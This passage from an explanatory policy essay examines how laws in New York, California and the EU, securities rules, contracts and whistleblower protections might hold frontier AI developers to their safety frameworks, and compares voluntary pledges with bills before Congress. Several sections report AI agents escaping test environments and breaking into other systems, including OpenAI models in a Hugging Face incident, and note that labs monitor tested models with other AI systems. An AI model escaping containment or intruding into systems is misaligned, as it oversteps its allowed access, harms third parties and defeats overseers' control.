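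A company that size could treat a $1 million fine as a minor business expense, as the game suggests. The fines could still matter if a court counts many violations, or if an official finding of a breach frightens customers. New York's law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules as well as enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use this power, which California's law does not provide, to specify what a framework must contain without waiting for the legislature.

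### The European code

The EU has already gone further in setting out what a company's safety framework must contain. A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must give the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk, as Stelling and colleagues describe.

The possible penalties are also much larger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine large providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. In the invented game, even a 2 per cent chance of that fine would outweigh the gain from releasing early.

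The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over AI agents that left their test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, European law has much the same gap as California's, because the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened before the models involved were on sale.

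### Investors, customers and staff

When a company sells new shares to the public, buyers can sue if the registration document contains an important false statement, generally without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also take action. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, but it has no comparable case about a promise on catastrophic risk.

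This pressure may partly explain why Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But companies also have a reason under securities law to issue broad warnings, because investors have little ground to complain about a danger the company described. Basu notes that a leaked draft of the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects the company from lawsuits without committing it to do anything about the risk.

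Business customers could get more definite promises by writing them into contracts, such as a right to see test results or to leave without penalty if the supplier weakens its safety framework. A hospital group could enforce such a term without a new law or a regulator's help. However, standard terms for AI services usually limit what the supplier owes, and only large buyers have much room to negotiate. Disputes may also go to private arbitration, where nobody else learns of them.

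Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken a promise. On the day of the White House accord, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under SB 53, according to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may not stop certain employees from disclosing information if those employees reasonably believe that the company endangers public health or safety or has broken the law. This protection covers many broken promises, because a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. Whistleblowers can also sue over violations of their rights and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins.

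The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A salesperson who hears that the company skipped its tests would have to rely on other laws.

### Why punishing broken promises may weaken them

Once a broken promise can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer a vague promise, or none at all. A company that promises to test every model for 90 days clearly breaks its promise if it stops on day 89, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to test "thoroughly". SB 53 does little to keep companies from choosing the vaguer wording, because it lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

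It is hard to tell whether legal risk has made companies' promises weaker or vaguer. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but gave other reasons. xAI had already softened its framework in August 2025, before Newsom signed the law. Most frameworks in the SaferAI study were vague even when no one could fine a company for breaking them. Competition and ordinary caution can evidently lead companies to write vague promises without legal penalties, though legal risk gives them one more reason to.

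A similar worry is that executives will learn to keep incidents quiet if companies that disclose them are sued and silent ones are not. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the 80 incidents it admitted to his office. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped from a test environment, and that the others' silence did not mean they had no such incidents.

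The best answer to both problems is to stop letting companies choose how much to promise. A law can set a minimum for every framework, as the European code does for its signatories, and can require all developers to report when a model escapes a test environment, even if no one is hurt. Companies could then no longer avoid liability by making vague commitments or staying silent.

### The case for voluntary measures

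Basu reports that President Trump compared the September 2026 accord to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. That November, Trump told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The administration's main concern is that regulation would slow American companies and help China.

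One argument for voluntary measures is speed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it will bind nobody until 2027, by which time companies will have replaced several generations of models. A company can also correct a bad voluntary rule in a week, while a bad law may last for years. Hochul complained that the bill she had signed imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and New York had to rewrite it within months. Newsom, who vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, thought that bill could give the public a false sense of security.

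Voluntary measures can also let governments see a rule in use before they impose it. Several people made this argument to Transformer in 2024, and later events support it. Companies began writing safety frameworks on their own in 2023, promised in Seoul to publish them, and then had to do so under SB 53. After his veto, Newsom convened experts to work out what a law should contain, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. Legislators probably could not have agreed so easily to require a document that no company had written.

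### The case against relying on them

Critics mostly accept that pledges can be a useful first step, but object that governments stop there. Grant Fergusson of the digital policy campaign group EPIC told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. Chris Painter of METR said in the same article that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". According to Johnson, METR has since told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain those models.

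Campaigners became blunter after the Hugging Face incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told KQED it was "pretty nuts" that OpenAI's models had broken into another company and that OpenAI could not say how to prevent it from happening again. Another pledge would not easily answer his complaint, because OpenAI had already promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, and the models escaped during such a test.

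It is harder to show that pledges delay legislation. More than three years after the 2023 commitments, Congress has not passed binding rules. But it also failed to pass a general privacy law for decades when nobody had made it a comparable promise, so the pledges may have made little difference. The 2026 accord is a clearer example of the danger. Sacks treated it as the solution, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

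In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

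In the two-company game, a law that made both companies wait would raise each one's profit from 40 to 60, so a company could sincerely want a law for safety reasons and also benefit from it. Sacks is right that regulation can favour large companies that can afford lawyers. Yet SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the opposite of what a large company would choose to keep small ones out. Whether Amodei's proposals would favour large companies depends on who has to comply with them.

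### The bills before Congress

A comprehensive AI bill has not passed even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

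They differ in how much else they would make compulsory:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable to third parties for what their models do unintentionally. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

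Schiff's approval rule would change the two-company game most directly, because neither company could release early without permission. The SAFE AI Act would extend to the period before release, when the Hugging Face break-in happened. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would still rely largely on their own promises and on state law until mid-2028.
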